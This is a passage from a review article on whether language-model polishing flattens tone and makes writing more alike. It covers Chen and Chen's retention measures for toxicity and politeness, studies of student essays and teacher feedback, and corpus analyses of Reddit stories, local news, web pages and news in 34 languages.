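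Four small open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and three from Alibaba's Qwen family, polished the messages. The main prompt was one a user might type: "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." For comparison, Chen and Chen also translated every message into German and back, which paraphrases a text without trying to improve it. Any extra loss from polishing should therefore come from the changes the models make to improve the writing.

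Chen and Chen used programs as the readers. For each signal, they trained one on original messages to predict the human ratings, then had it score the original and polished versions of new messages. In one pair of comments, people had rated the first 0.17 for toxicity and the second 0.89, and the program scored the originals 0.33 and 0.93. After Llama polished both, changing "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", the scores fell to 0.04 and 0.01, so the comment that people had rated more toxic now scored lower.

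Chen and Chen summarise the loss with a measure called retention:

retention = corr(ρ(Π(m)), s) / corr(ρ(m), s)

Here m is the original message, Π(m) is the polished version, ρ is the reader's score and s is the human rating of the original. The correlation, corr, measures how well the reader's scores put the messages in the same order as the human ratings. For toxicity it was 0.830 on the originals and 0.345 after Llama's polishing, so retention was 0.345 / 0.830, or 42%. (Irony and the two controls are categories, so for these Chen and Chen compared measures of classification accuracy.)

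| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the original text changed | 36% | 25% | 13% | 10% | 21% |
| Toxicity | 42% | 76% | 90% | 94% | 92% |
| Politeness | 67% | 90% | 95% | 97% | 89% |
| Distress | 86% | 98% | 98% | 101% | 98% |
| Emotion intensity | 93% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 93% |
| Empathy | 95% | 108% | 107% | 105% | 100% |
| Irony | 101% | 100% | 101% | 101% | 97% |
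| Positive or negative sentiment (control) | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Topic (control) | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |

A figure above 100% means that the reader did slightly better on the polished messages than on the originals.

The amount of editing explains much of the difference between the models. Across 14 combinations of model and request, retention of toxicity fell by about 9.7 percentage points for each additional 10% of the text that a model changed. Retention fell by 7.8 points for politeness, 2.5 for emotion intensity, 2.1 for distress and less than one for every other measure.

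Which words change also matters. Back-translation altered 21% of the text and kept 92% of the toxicity signal, while Qwen2.5-7B altered only slightly more and kept 76%. Llama removed repeated punctuation from 84% of the messages that had any, swear words from 82% and exclamation marks from 71%. Style guides usually advise cutting all of these, but people also use them to show hostility. Swearing alone correlated at 0.46 with the human ratings of toxicity.

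A single sentiment score can easily miss such a loss. Llama's polishing removed more than half of the toxicity signal, but a program could still sort tweets into positive, negative and neutral as accurately as before.

### Where the differences disappear

Retention measures how much of a signal polishing loses, but not whether the loss falls on mild messages or extreme ones. To find out, Chen and Chen borrowed an idea from audio engineering. A compressor is a device that turns down the loud parts of a recording and leaves the quiet parts mostly alone. They fitted the same kind of curve to the reader's scores:

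h ≈ a + β₋ × min(g − τ, 0) + β₊ × max(g − τ, 0)

For messages at a given level of the human ratings, g is the reader's average score before polishing and h is the average score afterwards. The constant a sets the height of the curve, which bends at τ and has slope β₋ below the bend and β₊ above it. A slope of 1 would preserve the differences between messages, and a slope of 0 would erase them.

When Llama polished comments, a one-point difference in toxicity between two groups of mild comments shrank to 0.59 points, while the same difference between two groups of hostile comments shrank to 0.06. The most toxic fifth of comments seemed 1.88 standard deviations less toxic after polishing, and the least toxic fifth seemed 0.16 less toxic. Politeness changed in a similar way, rising by 0.70 standard deviations in the rudest fifth of requests and 0.22 in the politest fifth.

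Distress followed a different pattern, which is the best available explanation of how emotional language can increase while emotional range falls. After polishing, the calmest fifth of messages seemed 0.61 standard deviations more distressed, and the most distressed fifth seemed 0.27 more distressed. The average therefore rose while the two ends moved closer together. Empathy changed in the same way, but by less.

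Chen and Chen also split the variance of the reader's scores into the part that the human ratings explain and the part they don't. The sum of the two parts directly measures how different the messages seemed to the reader from one another, both before and after Llama polished them.

| | Total variance, originals | Total variance, polished | Part explained by human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.66 → 0.04 |
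| Politeness | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.08 |
| Distress | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.21 → 0.11 |
| Empathy | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.09 → 0.07 |
| Emotion intensity | 1.02 | 1.08 | 0.58 → 0.53 |

The spread of toxicity scores fell by two-thirds, and nearly all of this loss was in variation that carried information about the message. Correcting only careless typing would have removed the meaningless variation and left the rest. After back-translation, by comparison, the total variance for toxicity was almost unchanged, at 1.02.

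Emotion intensity is an important exception, because its spread didn't shrink. Llama mostly erased insults, contempt and rudeness. A tweet that expressed a strong emotion still read as strongly emotional after polishing, as long as the feeling didn't depend on abuse. These results suggest a narrower effect than Chen and Chen describe when they write that a model can erase the difference between a calm message and a furious one. The furious bank customer might still come across as angry, but no longer as abusive.

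This account fits the rise in emotional words that Abdulhai and colleagues found, but nobody has tested both effects on the same texts. The students' essays were long arguments about technology, while Chen and Chen used short messages. Abdulhai and colleagues report average changes in emotional words, so the essays may or may not have lost variety as they became more emotional.

### Whether readers can adjust

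People may learn to read polished messages differently. If everyone's complaints become two points calmer, an experienced complaints handler can mentally add the two points back. Chen and Chen call this kind of loss a shift. In what they call a collapse, a mildly annoyed customer and a furious one end up with almost the same sentence, and even an experienced handler can't tell which is which.

To separate the two, they trained a new reader on polished messages and tested it on other polished messages. For toxicity in messages polished by Llama, the new reader's correlation with the human ratings was 0.533. The original reader's correlation was 0.830 on unpolished messages and 0.345 on polished ones, so the new reader recovered 39% of the loss ((0.533 − 0.345) / (0.830 − 0.345)). It recovered 54% of the loss for politeness and none for distress or emotion intensity.

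Chen and Chen conclude that the rest of the toxicity signal has mostly gone. That may be right, but the experiment tested only one kind of reader, trained on about 4,000 messages, and each reader was trained only once. Retraining sometimes made the results worse. After back-translation, the new reader's correlation for emotion intensity was 0.680, compared with 0.717 for the old one. A larger reader trained on more examples might recover more than 39%.

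Qwen3-14B also judged the messages, without any special training. The correlation between its judgments and the toxicity ratings fell from 0.52 on the originals to 0.19 after Llama polished them. Telling it that a model had polished the message and asking what the original writer felt recovered only 6% of the loss. Knowing that a chatbot has polished a message may therefore not help a reader much.

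No people read the polished messages in this study. A colleague who knows the writer is never this formal might suspect that something is wrong, and would usually have earlier emails to compare. The study also covers only English, and the models polished each message without seeing the rest of the conversation.

The four models are much smaller than the ones behind popular chatbots, which could edit more lightly or more heavily. Qwen3-14B, the largest of the four, did little damage, but the commercial models tested by van Nuenen and by Abdulhai and colleagues changed much of the writing they received. If the loss depends mainly on how much a model rewrites, using a larger model won't be enough to prevent it.

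### When only some writers polish

Some people polish their messages and others don't. Chen and Chen simulated this by having Llama polish the messages of a random share of writers. They then used the original reader to rank everyone by toxicity, and scored each ranking from 0 to 1 with NDCG, a measure that gives most weight to getting the top of the list right. The score was 0.89 when nobody polished, 0.85 when half did and 0.68 when everyone did.

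When half the writers polished their messages, the overall score fell only slightly, but the program found 73% of the most hostile tenth among writers who hadn't polished and only 6% among those who had. The score stayed high because unpolished hostile messages still filled the top of the list. A bank that used the program to answer its angriest customers first would therefore mostly answer those who hadn't used a chatbot.

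Whether this is a problem depends on why someone is ranking the messages. Chen and Chen have moderators in mind, but moderators usually try to protect readers from abuse. A comment that Llama has stripped of its insults may no longer need moderating, so its low score could be correct. The loss matters more when someone needs to know about the writer, for example to spot an employee who has become hostile to a colleague. The results are more reassuring for people who need help, since the rankings for distress hardly changed as more writers polished their messages.

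Llama also refused to rewrite 7.5% of the comments in the toxicity test, almost all of them very hostile. The 42% retention figure excludes these comments and would be 31% if readers received the refusal instead of the message. People whose requests are refused can still send the original, although Chen and Chen describe the most extreme writers as "silenced". If many did, the most hostile messages would stand out even more against everyone else's polished prose.

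### Asking the model to keep the tone

A writer who wants to avoid this can ask for a lighter edit. Chen and Chen tried three other requests, asking the model to correct only the grammar, to make the message sound more professional, or to polish it while keeping its exact tone, attitude and emotional intensity.

| Request | Llama: text changed | Llama: toxicity kept | Llama: politeness kept | Qwen3-14B: text changed | Qwen3-14B: toxicity kept | Qwen3-14B: politeness kept |
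|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar only | 6% | 98% | 99% | 3% | 100% | 99% |
| Polish | 36% | 42% | 67% | 10% | 94% | 97% |
| Polish but keep the tone | 37% | 64% | 74% | 2% | 100% | 99% |
| More professional | 63% | 28% | 42% | 29% | 60% | 81% |

When instructed to preserve the tone, Qwen3-14B did so by changing almost nothing, even less than when it corrected only grammar. Llama changed as much as it did without the instruction, and kept somewhat more of the toxicity signal but slightly less of the distress. Neither model substantially improved a message while preserving its tone. Chen and Chen think this is hard to avoid, because an exclamation mark can be a careless habit or a sign of real anger, and the text alone may not show which. A model with information about how the person usually writes might do better, but they didn't test one.

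Asking for a more professional message did the most damage with both models, including the one that otherwise edited lightly. The three bank customers made this same request. They might have sounded more like themselves if they had asked only for grammar corrections, but the complaints handler would not have benefited from a clearer order and a firmer tone.

Van Nuenen gave larger commercial models a similar instruction, to improve the story while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone. The average stylistic change was 32% smaller than with a plain request for improvement. The instruction worked best on features the models tend to add, cutting the increase in emotional words by a little over half. It did much less to protect features they tend to remove, such as first-person pronouns and function words, whose loss shrank by only 10–15%.

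With Claude, the same instruction made the stories more alike than the plain request did. Each story changed less on average, but variance fell in 95% of the features instead of 78%, and the stories' average distance from their common centre fell by 16% instead of 9%. The instruction caused no comparable increase in similarity with GPT-5.4 or Gemini.

One of Claude's rewrites suggests a possible reason. A person had described cheering up a stranger online and feeling "the purest form of happiness". Asked to preserve the writer's voice, Claude wrote "Not proud, not accomplished—just genuinely, quietly happy". Van Nuenen suggests that Claude treated the request as permission to make the voice more expressive. If Claude adds the same kind of expressiveness to every story, the collection could lose more of its variety even while each text stays closer to its original on most features.

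## Has learner writing become more alike?

Students' writing has become more positive and more formal on average since ChatGPT's release, but there is much less evidence that students now write more like one another. The clearest convergence in real student texts is in US college admissions essays, where it affects ideas more than wording. Learner writing (by school pupils, university students and people writing in a second language) is still a good place to look for homogenisation, because many learners answer the same question and universities often have answers from long before chatbots.

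### More positive and more formal

Susanto and colleagues argue that newer models reduce the emotional variety of students' writing. In two-hour workshops at Hong Kong secondary schools, they taught students how to write a story and prompt a model. Students then had up to two weeks to finish a short piece in English, a foreign language for them. In 2022, 44 students wrote stories with early models such as GPT-2. After ChatGPT's release, another 46 wrote feature articles with chatbots that could draft the whole piece.

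Students with the newer models wrote more positively, and the difference was largest among those with the lowest marks. The researchers think this is because of how weaker students used the models. The early models produced at most a few sentences at a time, which these students struggled to join together. With the newer ones, they could copy whole passages, which tended to be upbeat.

This could well explain a rise in the average, but the study never measured spread. The paper's discussion nevertheless presents the suggested fall in variety as fact and applies it to most of the texts.

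A larger rise in sentiment among students with low marks doesn't necessarily bring them closer to students with high marks. Suppose students with high marks average 0.6 for sentiment whichever models they use. If students with low marks rise from 0.2 to 0.6, the two groups end up level. But if they rise from 0.6 to 0.9, the groups start level and move apart. The spread within each group could also have changed in either direction.

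The groups are hard to compare. Susanto and colleagues sorted students by the mark for their finished text. The newer models probably helped to raise those marks, and far fewer students who used them ended up in the lowest group. The change from stories to articles could also have affected the tone. The paper lists Claude 3 and 3.5 among the newer models, which Anthropic released in 2024, but gives June 2023 as the end of data collection. Either the list or the date must be wrong, so it isn't clear which models the students used.

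The study contains a hint of convergence in reading difficulty, but not in sentiment. With the newer models, students with high, middle and low marks wrote prose of about the same difficulty on nearly every readability formula, which mostly count things like syllables and words per sentence. One would normally expect stronger learners to write more complex English, so the models may have hidden a real difference between students. Vocabulary showed no such convergence. The newer models were associated with the biggest gains in lexical diversity among students with the highest marks, which may have widened the gap.

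*Style, Sentiment, and Quality of Undergraduate Writing in the AI Era* (2025) analysed 4,820 research reports written by 2,000 psychology undergraduates at the University of Warwick between 2016 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the reports became more formal than earlier trends predicted. Their vocabulary was more varied and sophisticated, and they turned more verbs into nouns, as when "we compared" becomes "a comparison". They also became more positive, whatever the topic and whether or not the results were statistically significant, so more successful experiments can't fully explain the change in tone.

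The researchers also had GPT models rewrite reports from before ChatGPT, and the rewritten versions were more like the later reports in both style and sentiment. Together with the timing, this is good evidence that language models contributed to the change. It isn't conclusive, because a human editor aiming for polished academic prose might have made similar changes.

Use of "delve" rose sharply until 2024 and then fell in 2025. The researchers suggest that students may have been hiding their use of AI. Newer models may also use the word less, since its use also fell in papers at the human-computer interaction conference. In either case, the fall is not evidence that students stopped using chatbots. No student disclosed any AI use, despite clear guidelines, so the researchers can't tell users from non-users. The rise in formality could come from most students using AI for light polishing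 or from a minority using it to write whole sections.

Grades and examiners' feedback showed no clear change. The abstract mentions no measure of spread, so the findings it reports are a shift in the average. In the University of Warwick press release *Positive & Polished* (2025), first author Matthew Mak says the more positive tone raises concerns that AI could be homogenising students' voices. This concern is reasonable, but it isn't one of the study's results.

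### More varied words, more similar ideas

The first version of *Impersonal Statements* compared college admissions essays by 83,160 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release, following an analysis plan registered in advance. These essays are meant to be personal, and the colleges prohibit applicants from using AI to write them. The later essays used more varied words but expressed more similar ideas.

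The apparent contradiction between these results comes from differences in which texts the researchers compared. According to To Vima, they measured the variety of words, the variety of ideas within an essay, and how distinct each essay was from the others. Only the last measure compares one writer with another.

Suppose one applicant writes about sweeping the floor of her grandfather's shop and another writes about losing a chess final. The first uses the word "shop" nine times. A chatbot replaces some of these with "storefront", "counter" and "livelihood", and adds that the work taught her resilience. It also varies the wording of the chess player's essay and adds a closing paragraph on how defeat taught him perseverance. Each essay now has a more varied vocabulary, and even the two lessons are worded differently, but both essays have become stories about growing through hardship.

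The same thing could happen within a single essay. If the chatbot ties every paragraph of the shop essay back to resilience, the sentences will be closer in meaning even as their vocabulary expands. Moon and colleagues also found this pattern when they extended the research to 372,793 applicants. After ChatGPT's release, the sentences within an essay became less varied in meaning, and so did the essays as a group.

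The second version of *Impersonal Statements*, with over 160,000 essays, ruled out an earlier start to the trend and the pandemic as an explanation. But other events came soon after ChatGPT, such as the US Supreme Court's June 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions, which may have changed what applicants chose to write about. The strongest reason to think language models contributed is that Moon and colleagues found the same combination of varied words and similar ideas in controlled experiments.

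The abstracts give no effect sizes. With hundreds of thousands of essays, even a tiny change would be statistically significant, so the convergence might be too small for an admissions officer to notice.

Readers may even prefer the more uniform essays. Raters judged the later essays more creative, and Moon and colleagues found that the wider vocabulary explained this. The variety of words outweighed the loss of variety in ideas, even when raters considered many essays together. According to To Vima, an AI evaluator that the researchers trained on expert ratings learned the same preference. If admissions officers judge essays this way, applicants have little reason to avoid a chatbot's themes as long as their vocabulary is rich.

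The wording of admissions essays may have converged too. Times Higher Education's *Low-income students more likely to submit AI admissions essays* (2026) reports that language has become more homogeneous since 2022 in tens of thousands of essays at a selective college. This may be compatible with the finding that words became more varied, since van Nuenen's rewrites showed both changes at once.

### When researchers measure the spread

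In one large collection of student essays, differences in style grew after ChatGPT's release. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (Leppänen, Aunimo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 56,878 short essays by 3,582 people taking a free massive open online course (MOOC) on the ethics of AI. The essay questions stayed the same from 2020 to 2024. The table compares essays from before ChatGPT with those from at least a year after its release.

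| | Average before | Average after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (words and punctuation marks) | 150.5 | 230.1 | 104.3 | 171.0 |
| Number of sentences | 6.85 | 9.76 | 5.82 | 7.76 |
| Length of sentences | 24.9 | 25.6 | 11.6 | 17.9 |
| Type-token ratio | 0.617 | 0.577 | 0.091 | 0.113 |
| Readability score | 12.7 | 15.3 | 4.8 | 7.7 |

Every standard deviation rose, by 24% to 64%. Some of this is because the essays got longer, since longer texts have more room to differ in length. But the standard deviation of sentence length rose by 55% even though the average sentence length hardly changed.

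The most likely explanation is that some students used a model and others didn't, as in the earlier example of the office where only two of five colleagues polished their writing. Suppose 60% of students wrote as before, averaging 150 words with a standard deviation of 104. The other 40% used a chatbot and averaged 350 words, with a standard deviation of 60. The overall average would be 230, as in the real data, and the standard deviation would rise to 132. Essay lengths across the class would therefore look more varied, even though the chatbot users' essays had become more alike in length.

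Leppänen and colleagues can't identify who used a model, so they can't test this explanation. Their figures also combine all the assignments in the course, which could hide convergence among answers to the same question.

Two of the averages are also easy to misread. The type-token ratio may have fallen only because the essays were about 50% longer, not because their vocabulary was less varied. The readability scores, which the paper describes as Flesch Reading Ease, look much more like Flesch–Kincaid grades, which estimate the school grade needed to understand a text. For 25-word sentences with 1.6 syllables per word, Reading Ease is about 46 and the Flesch–Kincaid grade is about 13. The paper concludes that the essays became easier to read because a higher Reading Ease score means easier text. If the scores are grades, the essays became harder to read, as one would expect if they had become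 more formal.

Words typical of chatbot writing also became more common in these essays. "Delve" became ten times as frequent and "crucial" nearly eight times. But "delve" would still appear in only about one essay in 150, so we can learn almost nothing from it about how similar most of the essays were.

Students' choice between two names for the same technology is better evidence of convergence. Before ChatGPT, they wrote "recommendation system" about 67% of the time and "recommender system" the rest. Afterwards, they wrote "recommendation system" 98% of the time. The chance that two randomly chosen mentions would match therefore rose from 56% to 96%. This is a loss of variety, but it concerns a single pair of rare terms, and usage outside the course may have changed in the same way. Leppänen and colleagues say their analysis can't identify the cause.

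*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* tested the opposite situation, in which the same model rewrites every student's essay. It used 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the US electoral college. GPT-5 mini rewrote each essay three times, each time with a different instruction, and also wrote 1,375 new essays, for a total of 6,875. The first instruction was only to improve the essay. The second was to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and rebuttals, and connect the paragraphs more logically. The third was to rewrite the essay in the model's own way.

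GPT-5 then scored every essay on five aspects of its structure. The table shows how the variance of each score changed compared with the students' originals.

| | Improve | Strengthen the argument | Rewrite freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion (how well the parts connect) | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of perspectives | +30% | +4% | +46% |
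| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

Rewriting made the essays more alike in cohesion. Under the simplest instruction, the least cohesive third rose from an average of 2.09 out of 5 to 4.07, while the most cohesive third rose from 3.49 to 4.12, so the gap between them shrank from 1.40 points to 0.05. The rewritten essays still differed a little in cohesion, but these differences were almost unrelated to how cohesive the students' own drafts were.

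The essays became more alike in depth of argument under two instructions and more varied under the other. The paper concludes that homogenisation depends on how people use AI and isn't intrinsic to the technology. That conclusion is too broad, because even when the model had detailed instructions, the essays lost over two-thirds of their variance in cohesion and 29% in originality of structure. The detailed instructions seem to have changed which features converged, but they didn't prevent convergence.

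The increase in the spread of argument-depth scores may also come partly from the scoring. The scale has five points, and GPT-5 probably gave mostly whole numbers. If 96% of essays score 3 and 4% score 4, the average is 3.04 and the standard deviation is 0.20, matching the paper's figures for the simple instruction. If 64% score 3 and 36% score 4, the average is 3.36, as it was for the detailed instruction, and the standard deviation is 0.48. The reported figure was 0.37, perhaps because the researchers averaged three scores for each essay. An average that falls between two points on the scale can therefore produce more spread by itself. The same problem could exaggerate the convergence in cohesion, where the average after rewriting was always close to 4.

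Essay length, which doesn't depend on GPT-5's judgement, also became more uniform. Its standard deviation fell from 918 characters to 600 when the model improved the essays, and to 720 when it strengthened their arguments, even though those essays were much longer than the originals. The increases in the last two rows of the table are less reliable because they differed between the two topics. Movement between abstract and concrete, for instance, became more varied in the essays on car-free cities but slightly less so in those on the electoral college.

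No student took part in the rewriting, so the experiment shows what could happen if a whole class pasted their essays into one model and submitted whatever it produced.

### Feedback instead of rewriting

Students may also encounter a model through comments on their drafts. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, compared 3,021 comments by 61 experienced US teachers with comments by six models on the same collection of school essays. The models' comments were 45–98% more similar to one another than the teachers' were on a measure of shared word sequences, and 27–50% more similar in meaning. When the researchers masked suggested wording and quotations from the essays, the gap in similarity of meaning grew to 48–59%, so it didn't come from the models quoting the same passages.

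The models also relied more on the kinds of feedback that were already common among teachers. A comment could belong to more than one category.

| | Teachers' comments | Models' comments |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a mechanical fix | 48% | 73% |
| Ask for more detail or explanation | 18% | 28% |
| Supply a correction | 25% | 56% |
| Give a command | 47% | 73% |

Questions were less common in the models' comments than in the teachers', as were requests to connect ideas across the essay or judge whether a passage worked. Prompting the models for more varied feedback mostly changed the vocabulary. Requests for mechanical fixes fell by only 9% and commands by 8%. Further training on teachers' comments made two small models produce more questions, but both models used stock phrases such as "Why is this relevant?" and repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as the teachers did.

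Comparing one model with 61 teachers makes sense if a school system might replace the teachers' comments with the model's. It doesn't show that the model is more repetitive than an individual teacher. A student with the same English teacher all year might also get much the same advice each time, though students in other classes would get different advice.

Tan and colleagues didn't study what students wrote after reading the feedback, so it is unclear whether similar comments lead to similar essays. The effect probably depends on the comment. Thirty students who receive a model's suggestion to add an example can each add a different one, but if they all receive a replacement sentence, their essays may end up with similar wording. This makes the replacement text more worrying than the similarity of the comments. When the researchers asked open-weight models (those anyone can download) for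 more variety, the models' suggested additions were 65% longer than the teachers', and their suggested rewrites were twice as long.

Teachers could filter a model's feedback before students see it. Wang and colleagues studied a system like this in 120 schools between May 2023 and July 2025, analysing 28,977 pairs of drafts and revisions by 10,195 students. A model commented on each draft, a teacher could edit or replace the comments, and the student then revised the essay. About 58% of the final suggestions closely matched the model's, while the rest were the teacher's own or differed substantially from the model's. Students seem to have acted on 92% of the teachers' suggestions and 85% of the model's, even though the system didn't label the source of each suggestion.

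Teachers rarely changed comments the model had already written, so they had less control over the feedback than it appears. When they started from the model's feedback, they made an average of 0.095 changes or additions, compared with 3.95 suggestions when they started from scratch. Most of the teachers' share of the feedback therefore presumably came from cases where they started from scratch. The system saved them a great deal of work, but it may have done little to vary the model's feedback.

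The essays' average emotional entropy, which measures how evenly their sentences are spread over eight emotions, rose from 1.115 in the drafts to 1.231 in the revisions. Students added mostly anticipation, joy and trust, while anger and disgust declined very slightly. Wang and colleagues call this a shift toward more "pro-social" writing. Because the increases were much larger than the decreases, students seem to have mainly added pleasant feelings rather than removed unpleasant ones.

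Essays can become more alike even as each one gains emotional range. Suppose one student writes a story in which every sentence is fearful, and another writes one in which every sentence is sad. Both stories have an entropy of 0. If each student then makes half of the sentences joyful, both entropies rise to 0.69, but the stories now share half their emotional content. The measure of differences between essays described earlier, which is the entropy of the whole class minus the average entropy of the essays, falls from 0.69 to 0.35.

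The published averages can't show whether this happened in the 120 schools. The study also has no control group, so students might have added just as much joy after comments from a teacher alone. Some of the feedback from the model and teachers was about emotion, and students usually followed it, so the increase may reflect that feedback more than any tendency of the model to write cheerfully.

### Mean shift or loss of spread

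Sorted by what they measured, the studies provide much more evidence of a mean shift than of a loss of spread.

| | Change in the average | Change in the differences between texts |
|---|---|---|
| Susanto and colleagues | More positive sentiment | Not measured |
| University of Warwick | More formal and more positive | None reported |
| Moon and colleagues | More varied words within each essay | Essays less distinct in their ideas |
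| Leppänen and colleagues | Longer essays, with more words typical of chatbots | Greater spread on every reported measure |
| *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* | Higher scores for structure and quality | Less spread in cohesion and originality, mixed results elsewhere |
| Tan and colleagues | More corrections and commands in feedback | Feedback more alike, students' writing not measured |
| Wang and colleagues | Wider emotional range within each essay | Not measured |

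Only the admissions research found a broad loss of variety in texts that learners wrote and submitted themselves, and the loss was in ideas. The rewriting experiment found convergence in structure, but students made no choices in it. None of these studies shows that the emotional range of learner writing has narrowed across a class or a year group.

Researchers could test this with texts they already have. The Warwick collection covers seven years before ChatGPT's release and the three years after it. Its reports average about 3,500 words, long enough to score each one reliably. The yearly standard deviation of sentiment and formality, calculated separately for each assignment, would show whether the students' reports became more alike as they became more polished.

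## Has public writing become more alike since ChatGPT?

Stories on one Reddit forum, articles on one local news site and abstracts of computer science papers have all become more alike in vocabulary since ChatGPT's release. Language models probably contributed, but research writing was already converging years earlier. Most other studies of public writing have tracked averages rather than how much texts differ from one another.

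### Reddit stories, local news and research abstracts

The most direct evidence comes from Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*. They collected 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum for fiction written in response to prompts, and 379,583 articles from Patch, a US local news site with nearly 20,000 contributors. They also collected the abstracts of 80,238 papers on computational linguistics and computer vision from the preprint server arXiv. All three collections start in January 2018. The stories and abstracts run to November 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, but the news articles stop one year after it.

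For each month, the researchers averaged the variances of the five features in their complexity score, four of which concern vocabulary. To look for a break at ChatGPT's release, they fitted this equation to each series:

variance = a + b₁ × time + b₂ × launched + b₃ × time since launch

Here a is the starting level, and "launched" is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards. The number b₁ is the trend before the release, b₂ is any sudden jump or drop at the release, and b₃ is how much the trend changed afterwards. If ChatGPT made no difference, b₂ and b₃ should be close to zero.

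They also used the Granger test to check whether the share of texts that a detector flagged as AI-written helps to forecast the variance.

| | Trend before launch | Sudden change at launch | Change in trend after launch | Does AI use help to forecast the variance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | Not significant | Downward | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Local news | Slightly upward | Large drop | Downward | No (p = 0.114) |
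| Research abstracts | Downward | Not significant | More steeply downward | Yes (p = 0.036) |

Variance fell in all three series after ChatGPT's release. In the abstracts, it had been falling since 2018, and it fell nearly three times as fast after the release. On Reddit, it began to fall only after the release. Both declines were gradual, as one would expect if more and more writers were adopting the same few tools.

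The sudden drop in local news is harder to blame on ChatGPT. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of web pages containing model-generated or model-edited text grew by only 0.2 percentage points a year until February 2023, so very few contributors can have been using the chatbot in its first weeks. A change at the site, such as a new template or type of routine listing, would explain a sudden drop better, although Sourati and colleagues don't report one. The later downward trend is barely significant (p = 0.049) and is based on just 12 months of data.

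Sourati and colleagues suggest that editorial standards may have protected local news from the effects of AI. But they chose Patch partly because it regulates its writers less than larger outlets do, so this explanation isn't very convincing. In their discussion, they also describe a sharp drop at ChatGPT's launch without mentioning that it occurred only in local news.

The Granger results are weaker evidence than the changes in trend. For Reddit, the test used the previous 20 months of data, which the researchers take as a sign that Reddit users adopted AI more slowly than academics did. But the series ends 24 months after ChatGPT's release, so only for the last four months was ChatGPT available throughout the previous 20.

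Also, 59 of the 83 months in the Reddit and abstract series came before ChatGPT, when nearly every text the detector flagged was presumably a false alarm. The test may therefore have partly picked up a link between how predictable people's own writing was and how much it varied. It also checks only whether the forecasts improve, and an improvement doesn't show whether increases in AI text were followed by less variety or more.

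The texts' average scores on the five features rose as the variances fell. Language models are a plausible cause, because they usually reduced the variance of these features when the same researchers used them to polish older stories and abstracts. But a change in who was posting could have had a similar effect.

### More em dashes and stock phrases

Showing that certain words and punctuation marks have become more common is much easier than showing that public writing has become more alike. For the Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Samuel Bestvater ran an AI-text detector on about 490,000 English-language web pages archived between January 2021 and July 2026. The detector flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026, but many of those pages were older than ChatGPT. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over one-third.

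The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages before ChatGPT existed, so false alarms can explain only a small part of these figures. AI authorship also varied by domain. In 2026, the detector flagged about 10% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and around 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

The following table shows how often some typical features of chatbot prose occurred per 10,000 words, counting only pages published since ChatGPT's release. (An Oxford comma is the comma before "and" in a list of three or more things.)

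| | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2023 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 42.6 | 55.5 |
| Words typical of chatbots | 11.9 | 21.4 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Bestvater reports that chatbot words have more than doubled since 2023, but most of that increase happened within 2023. The first sample could contain only pages from the previous few months, so it was probably small and perhaps unusual. From the second half of 2023 to 2026, chatbot words rose by only 21%. The increase in em dashes is more robust, because it is even larger when measured from the second half of 2023.

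Even a reliable doubling doesn't show that web pages have become more alike. Suppose a third of pages average 22 em dashes per 10,000 words, while the rest still average 5.8. The overall average would be 11.2, as in the real data, but the web would now contain two different habits instead of one. The difference between the two groups of pages adds this much to the variance:

p(1 − p)d²

Here p is the share of pages with the new habit, and d is the difference between the two averages. With p at one-third and d at 16.2, the extra variance is 58. Em dash use across the web would therefore vary more than before, unless pages within each group became much more alike. The extra variance is greatest when half the pages have the new habit, and it disappears when all of them do.

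A stock phrase also has to be very common to make much difference to how similar two texts are. If the share of pages containing a phrase triples from 1% to 3%, the chance that two random pages both contain it rises ninefold, but only to about one in 1,100. Thousands of such phrases could add up to a real convergence, but a short list of well-known ones isn't enough to show that this has happened.

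The same shift toward chatbot vocabulary appears in news in many languages. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) took up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020–2021, before ChatGPT. He gave GPT-4.1-mini the first half of each sentence and compared its endings with the real ones. In 12-word samples from the English endings, the model used "emphasize" 5,180 times and journalists 16 times.

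For each language, Juzek took the 20 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that the model overused most, and checked how often they appeared in real news. On average, they were 15.1% more frequent in 2023–2024 than in 2020–2021. Comparison words, which the model and journalists used equally often, became 4.5% less frequent. The overused words became more frequent in 26 languages, including German (71%) and English (26%), and less frequent in eight, including Persian, Japanese and Korean. With the top 50 words instead of the top 20, the average rise was 9.9%.

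Many of the overused words had similar meanings across languages. Verbs such as "emphasise" and "highlight" were among the model's most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, and nouns such as "importance" in 20. Juzek says this may push languages toward uniformity, but that it does not imply they are already becoming more similar overall.

These data can't show whether journalists have started to write more like one another either. The collection consists of shuffled sentences with no record of who wrote them or where they appeared, so researchers can't compare one article or newspaper with another. A change in the mix of outlets could also have altered the word counts, which might explain why the words became rarer in some languages. Juzek cites another study of English news that found more chatbot vocabulary but no clear evidence of homogenisation.

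### Variety and sentiment across the web

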